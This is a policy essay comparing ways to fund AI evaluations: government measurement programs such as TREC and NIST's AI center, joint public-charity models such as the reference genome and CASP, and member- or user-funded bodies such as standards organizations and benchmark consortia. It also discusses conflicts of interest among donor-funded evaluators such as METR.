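Before TREC, the largest test collection in common use held about 12,000 documents, and research groups measured their systems in different ways. Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, was building a much larger collection for the military research agency DARPA, and she persuaded DARPA to let other people use it. The first TREC contest used about 750,000 documents.

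A TREC collection consists of documents, a set of queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Every year, research groups run their systems on the same material and send in the results. NIST organizes the judging and then holds a workshop where the groups discuss what worked and what failed. Anyone can read the papers about six months later. In 1997, one team ran each year's version of its search system on the original 1992 collection and found that its results had improved by 20 to 25% a year. Evidently, the collection could still be used to distinguish better systems from worse ones after five years, which is a long time for an AI test.

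In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) tried to estimate what TREC was worth. They compared events with a hypothetical history in which no public agency had supported it. They also asked researchers how much value they had received from its collections, methods and workshops, a method economists call contingent valuation. Of the 404 people who replied, 93 were in the US. Twenty-eight worked at American companies, and their employers accounted for 58% of American companies' research spending in the field.

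| Measure, 1991 to 2009 | Respondents' organizations only | Scaled up to the whole US field |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefits | $105 million | $153 million |
| Total costs | $30 million | $30 million |
| Benefit per dollar, discounted at 7% a year | $3.35 | $5.07 |

Public agencies paid $29 million of the cost, or about $1.5 million a year, and users paid the rest in time and effort.

These returns look good, but they depend on respondents' own estimates of what a free service was worth to them. Respondents had no reason to be strict, and NIST commissioned the study. However, the table leaves out benefits to people who merely use search engines. Surveyed researchers credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. On that basis, Rowe and colleagues calculated that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching. That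 number is much less reliable, since it combines guesses about how much search had improved with guesses about the cause.

*Information about Information* (Link, Rowe and Wood, 2011), an academic paper on the program, is by three of the same four researchers, so it isn't an independent check. DSIT's broader estimate, that each pound of public research spending generates £8 of net benefits in the long run, is even less help because it is an average over all kinds of research. TREC very likely repaid its cost, though by how much is uncertain. It was also cheap enough to keep running, and NIST's *Impact* lists proceedings up to the 33rd conference, in 2024.

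NIST has also tested face recognition software since 2000. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against large sets of images that the developers never see. Many of the images come from visa applications, border crossings and police records. NIST charges developers nothing and publishes each one's results by name, adding results for new versions as they arrive. Companies take part voluntarily because buyers, including government agencies, look at the rankings.

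The tests have also produced findings that the industry had little reason to advertise. In 2019 NIST reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people if they were Asian or African American than if they were white.

AI evaluators would find parts of government face-recognition testing hard to copy. Governments routinely collect new photographs of faces through other work, but someone has to write each new problem for an advanced AI model. Face-recognition companies also hand over their software, which developers of the most advanced AI models are much less willing to do.

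### The case for public AI tests

IFP, the think tank whose essay on neglected tests came up earlier, has the most detailed proposal. It wants the US government to create an office called Targeted Evaluations for Long-term Objectives in Science, or TELOS, probably inside NIST. About ten program managers would pick subjects, pay outside experts to build and maintain the tests, and publish the scores on an official leaderboard. They would also take suggestions from researchers and support good existing benchmarks. A 12-month pilot would cost $50 million, half for five evaluations at $5 million each and half for staff, workshops and outside advice.

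IFP argues that governments should pay for evaluations partly because subjects like energy supply and military escalation are neglected. It adds that civil servants know things about national problems that a company or nonprofit would struggle to find out, and that official backing makes people take a test seriously. IFP's main example is a test in which AI systems would predict from early data whether a drug will succeed in its final trials. Nobody has built the necessary dataset because the records are scattered among companies, and no single company would gain enough from combining them.

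TELOS is mainly a plan for directing research. It would help fill gaps in the supply of useful tests, but most of its suggested subjects are things people want AI to do well, so it would need a different list of subjects to cover dangerous capabilities.

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that makes the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks. Its *Benchmarks Matter* recommends a federal hub that would maintain a portfolio of important benchmarks, coordinate testing across agencies and write regular scientific reports for policymakers. The hub would work with outside benchmark organizations "rather than build from scratch." The foundation is one of those organizations and might benefit, but the advice is still sensible because so much of the expertise is outside government.

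*The Benchmark Ceiling* makes the most far-reaching proposal. Esposito and Zhang want public institutes, modeled on NIST or the National Physical Laboratory, that would have to produce and maintain hard tests in many fields and report on them regularly. Their budget would depend on how fast models improve, and the law would protect them from the companies they test. Esposito and Zhang also propose a "benchmark observatory" to track how quickly tests stop being useful, which would supply some of the data their own model lacks.

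A government need not write every test it pays for. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* offers nine criteria for choosing a developer and applies them in two steps. The first step identifies who has the information and skills to build the test. The second narrows these candidates to those who are suitable, since an AI company may be very capable and still have a conflict of interest. For a test of whether a model gives away nuclear weapons secrets, the state has to lead, because hardly anyone outside government could lawfully check the answers. For a test of coding skill, plenty of groups are capable, and a grant to an independent one would probably be enough. The paper also recommends that governments support a market of evaluators through accreditation, public tools and help in getting access to companies' models.

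### What government AI institutes spend and publish

Britain and the US already have institutes that test AI. This table compares their budgets with what each government spends on measurement, using figures from DSIT and NIST.

| Country and year | Measurement | AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2026/27 | £131 million (National Measurement System) | £60 million (AI Security Institute) |
| US, fiscal 2026 | $332 million (NIST's core metrology and measurement services) | about $11 million (Center for AI Standards and Innovation) |

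The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before their public release, briefs policymakers and has more than £15 million in grant funding for outside research. DSIT originally planned to hold the institute's budget at £60 million a year until 2030, slightly less than the £66 million of 2025/26. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million. Spread evenly over the three years to 2030, that would raise its budget to £100 million a year.

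The American center, usually called CAISI, is part of NIST and much smaller. NIST has asked Congress for another $16 million and 34 more positions in fiscal 2027, which would bring CAISI's budget to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would fund rapid testing of American and foreign models, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and $5 million would fund research and published evaluations. Even then, CAISI's annual budget would be well under half of the $71 million in commitments that METR, a nonprofit, raised in six months.

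The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handle research funding and industrial policy. The office buys much of its technical help from outside organizations, including METR, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of AI safety work.

All three publish less than a metrology institute would. CAISI's target for 2027 is eight published reports on advanced models if it gets the increase, and four if it doesn't. At $27 million, eight reports would work out to about $3.4 million each, although the money also pays for research and for tests that stay private. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes a lot of research and some comparisons that name models. In one comparison, it found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills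 of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The AI Office tests models to enforce the law, so it has less reason to publish their scores. Outsiders can't calculate what share of the testing becomes public, because private tests for a developer or a ministry may leave no public record.

### Politics, pay and speed

A government that pays for tests can also decide their purpose. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, spreading it abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. In its budget request, NIST says the new money will promote "frontier AI that protects free speech and American values." An institute that exists partly to help American AI sell abroad has a conflict of interest when it tests American AI, even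 if no company pays it.

Government funding also depends on politics. NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested only $831.9 million for the whole agency, a cut of about $628 million. Congress gave it $1.847 billion, although $663 million of that was for projects picked by members of Congress. The administration asked for a similar cut the next year, including a cut of one-fifth to the budget for fundamental and applied metrology, the science behind measurement standards.

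Congress only partly protects this funding. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, show that the House's version of the 2027 budget would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the administration requested. According to Federal Budget IQ, a service that tracks federal spending, Congress's instructions for 2026 set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI work as a whole but only a maximum, $10 million, for CAISI.

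*The Benchmark Ceiling* answers part of this objection by calling for legal independence. In its model, new validity A depends partly on how accountable the institute is, a, which depends in turn on how open its procedures are, τ, and on its independence, χ:

A = A(H, I, a), where a = a(τ, χ)

In the model, H is access to expert evaluators, I is investment, and χ is independence from the companies being tested. A higher χ always means a better test, but the model has no term for independence from the government that pays. The UK institute is a directorate of a ministry and CAISI is part of an agency, so neither has the kind of legal protection that many countries give their central banks.

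The arrangement might work better if several governments paid. National metrology institutes regularly measure the same object and publish the differences, which makes it hard for an error by any of them to go unnoticed. If the British and American institutes tested the same model and published their findings, a result that suited one government would stand out.

NIST's request budgets $143,913 or $169,279 a year for each new AI scientist, far less than leading AI companies pay. Salaries for all 34 posts come to $4.9 million for a full year, so doubling them would use less than a third of the $16 million increase. The obstacle to higher pay is mostly the rules on government salaries, which a commissioning office like TELOS would avoid by paying outside experts at market rates.

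Slow hiring and budgeting are harder to fix. NIST assumes that its new posts will be empty for a quarter of the first year, so 34 posts provide about 25 people's work. Budgeting takes longer. In June 2026 NIST was preparing its request for fiscal 2028, which starts 16 months later. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, AI models will be able to do tasks 16 times as long by then, and a request that describes particular tests will be out of date before the money arrives. IFP wants its office to be free of rigid hiring rules, and the UK institute describes itself as built like a startup. A government could also approve a sum for several years without specifying which tests it will pay for, as DSIT does in outline.

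Government testers can see unreleased models and classified information about weapons, which are good reasons to have them, but this access can also lead to secrecy. A developer that gives them access before release may cooperate less if they publish embarrassing results, and officials may want to keep the results from adversaries. Some secrecy is compatible with public findings. NIST's face-recognition program, for example, publishes scores while keeping its test images private. This is more difficult with tests for dangerous capabilities because even a score can be sensitive, but an institute could still publish which models it tested, when and for what.

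### Units that last and tests that don't

A metal cylinder in a vault near Paris defined the kilogram from 1889 to 2019. Its loss rate, δ in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, was close to zero, so making it cost very little per year of use. An AI test, by contrast, can stop being useful before a government has finished paying for it.

Public funding would have to continue after the evaluations are built, because they lose value. Suppose each of TELOS's five evaluations costs $5 million to build and loses half its value every year. Replacing the lost value would cost about $12.5 million a year, which is more than CAISI's current budget. A one-year pilot would pay to build the evaluations but leave somebody else to pay for replacing them, which would cost more over time.

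But metrology is less static than the example of the kilogram suggests. Laboratories use up reference materials, so NIST has to keep making new batches. TREC added new kinds of contest as the field changed, including video search, spam and searching for evidence in lawsuits. Its evaluation methods also proved useful with other material. In the survey by Rowe and colleagues, 66 of the 93 American respondents had used them on collections that didn't come from TREC. A public AI institute could similarly maintain evaluation methods, including rules for how many times to run each task, how to check for contamination and how to report uncertainty, while buying new questions from whoever can write them.

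A public AI institute could still fall behind industry. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist at the time, wrote that TREC "revitalized research on information retrieval." But he told Rowe and colleagues that it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, because its collections hadn't kept up with the amount of data search companies used. Web search was then among the world's fastest-growing businesses, and a program that cost $1.5 million a year couldn't keep pace. A public AI institute is likely to have the same trouble with coding or general office work, where companies already spend heavily on tests. Its chances are better on subjects that companies neglect, where it doesn't have to outspend them.

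## The view that governments and foundations should pay jointly, as for the reference genome

When a government and charities share the cost of a public resource, neither can end it alone. Biologists' standard copy of the human genome was funded this way. Some of the best-known AI evaluators already have a similar mix of funders, with foundations and rich individuals giving most of the money and governments a little.

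### The public genome and its private rival

A reference genome is a standard DNA sequence that researchers compare other DNA against. A sequencing machine reads a person's DNA in fragments, and software finds where each fragment best matches the reference. Wherever the fragments differ from the reference, the person has a variant. Scientists assembled the human reference from the DNA of several anonymous volunteers, so it is a shared baseline and doesn't describe a typical or healthy person.

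The Human Genome Project built the reference genome between 1990 and 2003. American agencies spent about $2.7 billion on it in 1991 dollars. In Britain, the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, paid for the laboratory that did about a third of the sequencing.

In 1996 the heads of the largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. American policy had previously allowed six months. Funders could enforce the rule because a laboratory that broke it could expect the breach to count against its next grant application. The funders still accepted some intellectual property protection. *Fellowships, Grants, & Awards*, a 2004 call for research proposals, describes the policy of the National Institutes of Health as accepting such protection for discoveries tied to useful products, while promoting free access to research tools.

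In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the whole genome within three years. The public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft, to make most of the sequence public sooner. The Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its funding within days, which a government could hardly have done. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public project continued for two more years.

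Anyone could look at Celera's data for free, and academics could use it in non-commercial research. But nobody could pass it on, and commercial users had to negotiate a license. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. The public project was going to release the same genes by 2003, but Venter said these customers "didn't want to wait for it."

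*Academic medical centers as innovation ecosystems to address population –omics challenges* calls the race between the public genome project and Celera a kind of controlled experiment in open and proprietary research. The two projects weren't independent, though. The article credits the public project with helping to create Celera, and Celera's arrival made the public project hurry. We can't tell from the race alone which approach was better, but it did leave some genes under restrictions for a year or two while others were free from the start.

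### What Celera's restrictions cost

In *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (2012), the economist Heidi Williams used that difference to measure how the restrictions affected later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were available only from Celera for a time. She compared these with 2,851 genes that the public project had sequenced in 2001.

| Outcome | Celera genes | Public genes |
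|---|---|---|
| Average publications per gene, 2001 to 2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a human trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| A firmly established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If Celera's genes had been studied and used in diagnostic tests as often as the others, there would have been about 1,400 more publications and 40 more tests. But the public project had targeted medically important genes first, so Celera's were probably less promising to begin with. When Williams adjusted for each gene's position in the genome and how much scientists had published on it before 2001, the gaps shrank to between 12% and 35% of the average for all genes, which she summarizes as an effect of 20 to 30%.

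She also ran two tests that don't depend on comparing Celera's genes with better ones. The first followed each gene over time. While a gene was under Celera's terms, it had 0.11 fewer publications a year than otherwise expected, a drop equal to about 45% of the average. Publications jumped in the first year of free access and stayed higher, so scientists weren't just saving up papers until the restrictions ended.

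The other test used only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and earlier publications about a gene didn't predict which year it was re-sequenced. Scientists were soon publishing about as many new papers each year on the 2003 genes as on the 2002 genes. But years later they still knew less about the 2003 genes, and the difference was consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research.

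Williams suggests that the restriction mattered, even though it was short and academics could use the data for free, because some academics were unsure what the contract allowed. One told her she didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Companies risked having their ideas copied, because to negotiate a license they had to describe them to Celera, which was developing its own products.

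Celera probably caused the whole sequence to be finished sooner, so the study doesn't show that the world would have been better off without the company. Some of the missing research may also have moved to other genes. Williams suggests that a public body could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its data. A foundation could make the same offer to the owner of a commercial AI benchmark, perhaps for its retired questions and full results.

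*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) limits how far her earlier result extends. It found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research. Ownership itself may therefore do less harm than contracts that restrict who can use and share the data. For AI evaluation, this is an argument for letting outsiders reuse results and logs, whoever owns the test.

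The 24-hour rule is harder to copy, because AI developers can train on published questions. A funder could still require open release of methods, scores and old questions.

### Why rival drug companies shared a map

Companies also paid for part of this open science. People's DNA differs at millions of single-letter positions, known as SNPs, and a map of them helps researchers find genes that affect disease or the response to a drug. In 1999 ten large drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a charity, formed the SNP Consortium to make such a map. Each company put in about $3 million and the trust about $14 million. They planned to find 300,000 SNPs. By early 2001, the consortium and the public genome project had together mapped about 1.4 million, and anyone could use them.

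Contrary to the simple theory of free riding, the companies were paying for something their competitors could use for free. They had a reason to, because the alternative was expensive. Several smaller firms were building private SNP databases and seeking patents, so a drug company might have had to pay a different owner for each useful marker. Joining the consortium cost $3 million, less than a drug company's subscription to Celera for one year. The consortium also filed its own patent applications to establish that it had found the SNPs first and stop others from claiming them, but it didn't plan to enforce any patents.

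It also helped that the map was only a starting point. Drug companies compete over drugs, and none would lose sales if a rival knew where the SNPs were. The charity's money reduced each company's share of the cost and gave the project a partner with no drugs to sell.

AI developers might cooperate on similar terms to build things they all need, such as software for running tests or methods for detecting contamination. The consortium is weaker evidence that they would jointly pay for tests of dangerous capabilities, because those tests could delay a funder's own products, which the SNP map couldn't do.

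### Keeping a reference useful

The Human Genome Project announced that it had finished in 2003, but about 8% of the genome was still missing, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't piece together. The Genome Reference Consortium took over the corrections. Its members include the NIH's biotechnology information center, the Wellcome-funded Sanger Institute and the European Bioinformatics Institute, so the mix of public and charitable money outlasted the original project. The consortium released its last major version in 2013 and has since issued patches. Another team published the missing 8% in 2022. An NIH-funded group is now building a "pangenome" from many people's DNA, because a single reference represents some populations better than others.

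A laboratory also needs to check that its own machines read DNA correctly, which it can't do with a reference genome alone. For this, NIST and its partners in Genome in a Bottle sell vials of DNA from a few people whose genomes they have studied with many methods. A laboratory sequences the sample and compares its list of variants with the project's list, which is free. If the project lists 1,000 variants in some region and the laboratory reports 980, of which 970 are right, the laboratory has found 97% of the true variants, and about 99% of its reported variants are correct.

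This is close to what an AI benchmark does, and it has a similar weakness, because the answers are public and developers can tune their software to those few genomes. In a 2020 contest with the US Food and Drug Administration, the organizers held back new answers for two of the three genomes until everyone had entered. But the same samples can stay in use for years, because better software doesn't make the DNA itself easier to read.

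The closest match to a hard AI evaluation is CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. The biologist John Moult and colleagues started it in 1994. Every two years, experimental laboratories tell the organizers about unpublished protein structures that they have worked out or soon will. Contestants receive only each protein's sequence and predict its shape. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

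CASP gets fresh held-out questions as a by-product of other people's research, which solves two of the most expensive problems in AI testing. Nobody has to invent the questions, and contestants can't have trained on answers that didn't exist. Progress was slow for years until 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments. The result persuaded biologists that AI had largely solved structure prediction for single proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. CASP moved on to harder problems, such as groups of proteins that bind together.

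CASP's main NIH grant reportedly ran out in 2025, and Google DeepMind reportedly provided temporary funding. That kept the organizers at work, but it made the contest's most famous winner one of its funders and left open who would pay for later rounds.

The same agency had helped spend billions on the genome. Perhaps the genome was easier to fund because it had a finishing date, a rival to beat and a result politicians could announce. CASP could offer its funders only another round in two years. Success may even have hurt CASP, since a contest looks less necessary after someone has won convincingly. Hard AI evaluations are in the same position each time a model saturates them, which happens much faster. Having two funders doesn't solve this, because each can assume the other will pay for upkeep.

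A foundation could avoid the problem by endowing a test, which means investing a sum and spending only the returns. Maintaining five tests like those IFP has proposed would take $12.5 million a year, which would require an endowment of about $313 million at a 4% annual return. That is a lot for one donor, though small compared with what AI companies spend.

### Donors' money in AI evaluation

METR is the clearest example of a donor-funded AI evaluator. Its first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organization. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for work with the research organization RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities, and about $17 million of this went to METR. METR raised $71 million, about four times as much, in the six months to August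 2026. Spread over three years, that would be about $24 million a year, roughly twice CAISI's current budget.

METR plans to use the new money to study what AI agents can do on their own, track whether AI is speeding up its own development, assess companies' monitoring systems, and investigate incidents.

METR's listed donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. The list also includes the UK's AI Security Institute, so METR already has joint funding of a sort. It takes no money from AI companies and turns down donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Refusing employees' donations reduces what METR can raise, because those companies employ many of the people who care most about AI risk and can afford to give.

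Epoch AI depends more visibly on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. The grant is for general support, so it can pay for upkeep as well as new projects. Coefficient Giving's earlier grants included $2.7 million for tracking data centers and $70,000 for FrontierMath. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Epoch AI would struggle to replace the money.

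Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for AI assessments "unpredictable and insufficient." That support is unpredictable for all evaluators and still insufficient for smaller ones, though it is now harder to call it insufficient for METR.

### The dispute over donors' interests

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that putting a nonprofit between an investor and an evaluator removes the investor's influence. Rich people invest in AI companies and also give to charities that fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how much we would trust a group called Cleaner Futures if it assessed BP and Shell with money from their investors' charity.

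The connections he describes exist. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. Its rule on donations covers AI companies' employees but not their investors.

Bak-Coleman criticizes the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that includes METR. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, says in *Governance* that it founded and chairs the forum. In September 2026 the forum published an open letter about embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. More than 100 people signed it, including the heads of several evaluators and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks.

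The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar AI companies from owning or governing the evaluators they let in. Evaluators couldn't do other significant business with those companies or accept rewards that depended on their findings. They would control what they write, apart from limited redactions, and the companies couldn't retaliate over an unflattering result. The signatories also want evaluators to have funding that makes them confident they would survive such a result. The conditions cover the companies' power over evaluators in some detail, but they address the source of donors' wealth only through a general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.

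The forum's longer rules, known as AEF-1, date from December 2025. They bar the company under evaluation from having organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and they come with a checklist of possible conflicts of interest. They allow some payment. SecureBio, a forum member that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment. It discloses whether it took money and never lets payment depend on the results. METR refuses company money, which is stricter than the forum requires.

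In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looks for gaps in the AEF-1 checklist. The checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they left such a job last month or will start one next month. *PNAS*, a scientific journal, asks its contributors about the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman points out that one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Another METR researcher had recently left OpenAI before contributing to a report that covered it, which the report's checklist doesn't show. He also cites Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor in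 November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still has it, but wouldn't prohibit the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

He adds that an evaluator may go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. METR takes no money from companies but still depends on them in this way. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for instance, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

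People involved with the forum answered Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing him to AEF-1. METR says in its defense that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. Bak-Coleman's source for the job discussion is the disclosure section of METR's report, which partly supports this defense. METR also argues that independent funding lets it choose its own research. Its staff have found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, findings that an investor in either company might not have welcomed. The forum's letter presents its conditions as a minimum, and its signatories want stronger standards and enforcement.

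None of Bak-Coleman's examples shows that a donor or a job offer changed a finding, but his argument is about structure and public trust and doesn't depend on showing that. METR's own policy uses a similar test, whether a full account of staff conflicts would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment." Many outsiders would want to know that an evaluator was talking to the company about a job. Fewer would be troubled by a foundation whose founder owns some of the company's shares and has no say in the report, though they could reasonably ask how many shares the founder owns.

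Most of the gaps he found would be easy to close. Evaluators could report jobs and consulting from the past four years, and anyone in talks with a company could be excluded from assessing it. Large donors could disclose their stakes in AI companies. Banning former employees would be much harder, because few other people know how these companies work. Since government ministries don't usually own shares in Anthropic, more government money would also dilute the donors' influence.

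## The view that members and users should pay, as in standards bodies

A standard is an agreed specification, such as a method for testing helmets. Like a hard AI test, it can help many people who had no part in writing it. Yet organizations that publish standards have lasted for decades without depending on grants, by charging their members and users. Some computer benchmarks are already funded this way, and several companies that rank AI models use a commercial version of the same arrangement.

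### How standards bodies earn their money

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has 172 members, each representing one country. ASTM International, an American body, sets standards for products ranging from bridge cables to pickleball equipment. This table compares their 2024 operating income, using figures from ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* and ASTM International's *Annual Report 2024*.

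| Source of income | ISO | ASTM International |
|---|---|---|
| Members' dues | CHF 22.6 million (45%) | $2.7 million (2%) |
| Sales of standards and other publications, including royalties | CHF 22.0 million (44%) | $81.7 million (66%) |
| Laboratory services, including certification | none listed | $28.6 million (23%) |
| Other | CHF 5.3 million (11%) | $11.5 million (9%) |
| Total | CHF 49.9 million | $124.6 million |

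ASTM's 27,610 members pay about $100 each on average, so most of its income comes from sales. Its laboratory services include certifying protective equipment for manufacturers. Another program sends identical samples of building materials to more than 1,900 laboratories, which test them and compare their results.

ISO leaves certification to other organizations. A company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the ISO standard on managing AI, hires an outside auditor. The auditor checks the company's procedures, and people can learn little from a certificate about what the company's models can do.

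The accounts leave out the largest contribution, expert time. Volunteers write the standards, usually on salaries paid by their employers. ISO published 1,533 standards in 2024, and its income came to about CHF 32,500 per standard, which would hardly pay for a committee of specialists from many countries. Employers lend their engineers because a standard can affect what they sell and how much it costs to make.

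AI companies might lend staff to a testing committee for the same reason. But few people can write hard enough problems, and they are well paid, so volunteers could probably agree on how to run and report a test more easily than they could keep supplying new questions.

### Benchmarks run by computer companies

In the 1980s, computer makers advertised speeds they measured in their own ways, so buyers couldn't compare them. Two consortia formed in 1988 to fix this. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) became best known for tests of processors, and the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) for tests of database systems that handle work like orders and payments. Both turned benchmarks into club goods, which an owner can withhold from people who don't pay. The two consortia charge for different things.

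SPEC charges for its benchmark software. Members receive company-wide licenses and can publish as many results as they like. According to SPEC, dues are typically a few thousand dollars a year for each of its groups, plus a similar fee to join. Universities and other nonprofits can become associates for little or nothing, which lets them help develop benchmarks but not vote. Elected steering committees make most of the final decisions, though a group's full membership must ratify each new benchmark.

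The TPC gives away its specifications and charges for membership and for listing official results. TPC's undated *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* page puts dues at $15,000 a year. Non-members can also publish results but must follow the same procedure, which TPC's *Policies v6.20* describes.

The company runs the benchmark on its own system. A TPC-certified auditor, or a review board for some benchmarks, then checks that the company followed the rules. The company pays a filing fee and submits a report with enough detail for another member to repeat the test. Members then have a fixed period to challenge the result. Each full member has a vote on the council, and if the council finds that the result broke the rules, the TPC withdraws it and the company has to stop advertising it. A member that misuses results can also be fined up to $10,000 or expelled.

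Most TPC members sell computer systems. The TPC answers concerns about fairness by calling this "the foxes guarding the foxes." That's a reasonable answer for database speeds, because an inflated result takes sales from competitors who know how to find the trick. It would be less reassuring for a test of dangerous capabilities, because if an accurate test made every developer's model look dangerous, all the developers would want an easier one.

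MLCommons applies the same model to AI. Its MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists annual dues of $90,000 and a joining fee of $90,000 for companies with at least 500 employees. For smaller companies, each is $18,000. Members can submit results, and they review one another's submissions before publication. Affiliates, who pay nothing, can follow the open working groups but can't take part in the benchmarks.

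Academics can join MLCommons for free and get a vote. A large nonprofit or government agency pays the same $90,000 a year as a large company, and gets no vote.

### Companies that give away some results and sell others

A newer group of companies tests AI models and publishes enough of the results to attract paying customers.

Artificial Analysis runs a free website that compares models on ability, price and speed. It sells more detailed data and reports to businesses choosing AI products, and it sells private testing to AI companies. Model developers don't pay to appear on the public site.

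Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a free public ranking. It started selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. Within four months, by its own account, sales were running at about $30 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's requested budget for 2027. Arena has also let developers test unreleased models privately, which has led to a dispute over whether the ranking is fair.

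Vals AI tests models on professional work in fields such as law and finance. The first version of its financial research test had 537 questions. Vals AI published 50, offered 150 for license and kept 337 secret for its own scoring. Anyone can read the overall scores, but a bank or an AI company has to pay to practice on the licensed questions.

All three companies offer something valuable for free, including to researchers. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, based their study of AI prices partly on Artificial Analysis's public pages. They recovered past prices from Internet Archive copies of those pages, which showed only the cheapest offer for each model, not the full list of providers. A public statistics office would normally keep the whole series available, but a company has no duty to do so and might prefer to sell it.

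An AI developer may buy private tests from the company that ranks it publicly. That creates a conflict of interest even if nobody can buy a better score.

### The case for charging users

User fees can pay for upkeep, which grants and one-off public projects often don't cover. In 2024 ASTM published 148 new standards and revised 1,706 old ones, about one in eight of those in force. Companies that rely on a standard want the current version, so many subscribe. The owner of an AI test could sell subscriptions for the same reason if it replaced the questions every few months, and it would lose customers if it stopped.

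This discipline is imperfect. Wohnig and colleagues warn that private benchmarks can stagnate when interest fades, yet still influence what people believe about AI models.

Members also know things that outsiders don't. A database engineer knows which shortcuts would make a system look faster without helping its users, and can write a rule against them. The TPC lets companies reuse, in their own TPC tests, the code and settings that competitors disclose in their reports. Everyone then benefits from a clever method, and the results depend more on the products themselves.

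People are also more likely to use a test they have paid for. A government office might spend $5 million on a benchmark that nobody wants, whereas a company trying to sell one would soon notice the lack of demand. Vals AI, for example, has to choose tasks that law firms and banks recognize as work they do.

Ordinary membership dues would probably not cover the cost of very hard tests, though. Upkeep of IFP's five proposed tests, for example, could cost $12.5 million a year. MLCommons has a little over 125 members. If 125 members all paid the top rate of $90,000, they would raise $11.25 million, but many pay much less or nothing. Five leading AI developers could cover the cost at $2.5 million each, but they would be paying for tests of their own products.

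Wohnig and colleagues propose a cheaper membership scheme, PeerBench, in which teams would take a shared exam with secret questions and pay only for computing. A small laboratory could then compete on the same terms as a large company. But the fees wouldn't cover writing the questions, so PeerBench would depend on contributors who work for a good reputation within the system or for some other reward.

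### What paying members leave out

When users are supposed to pay for benchmarks, sellers tend to end up paying instead. The TPC's benchmarks help people who buy computers, yet few buyers join. The TPC explains that buyers don't see benchmarking as their job and have no compelling reason to spend thousands of dollars if the organization is doing its work properly. These buyers are free riding, which leaves the sellers with most of the votes.

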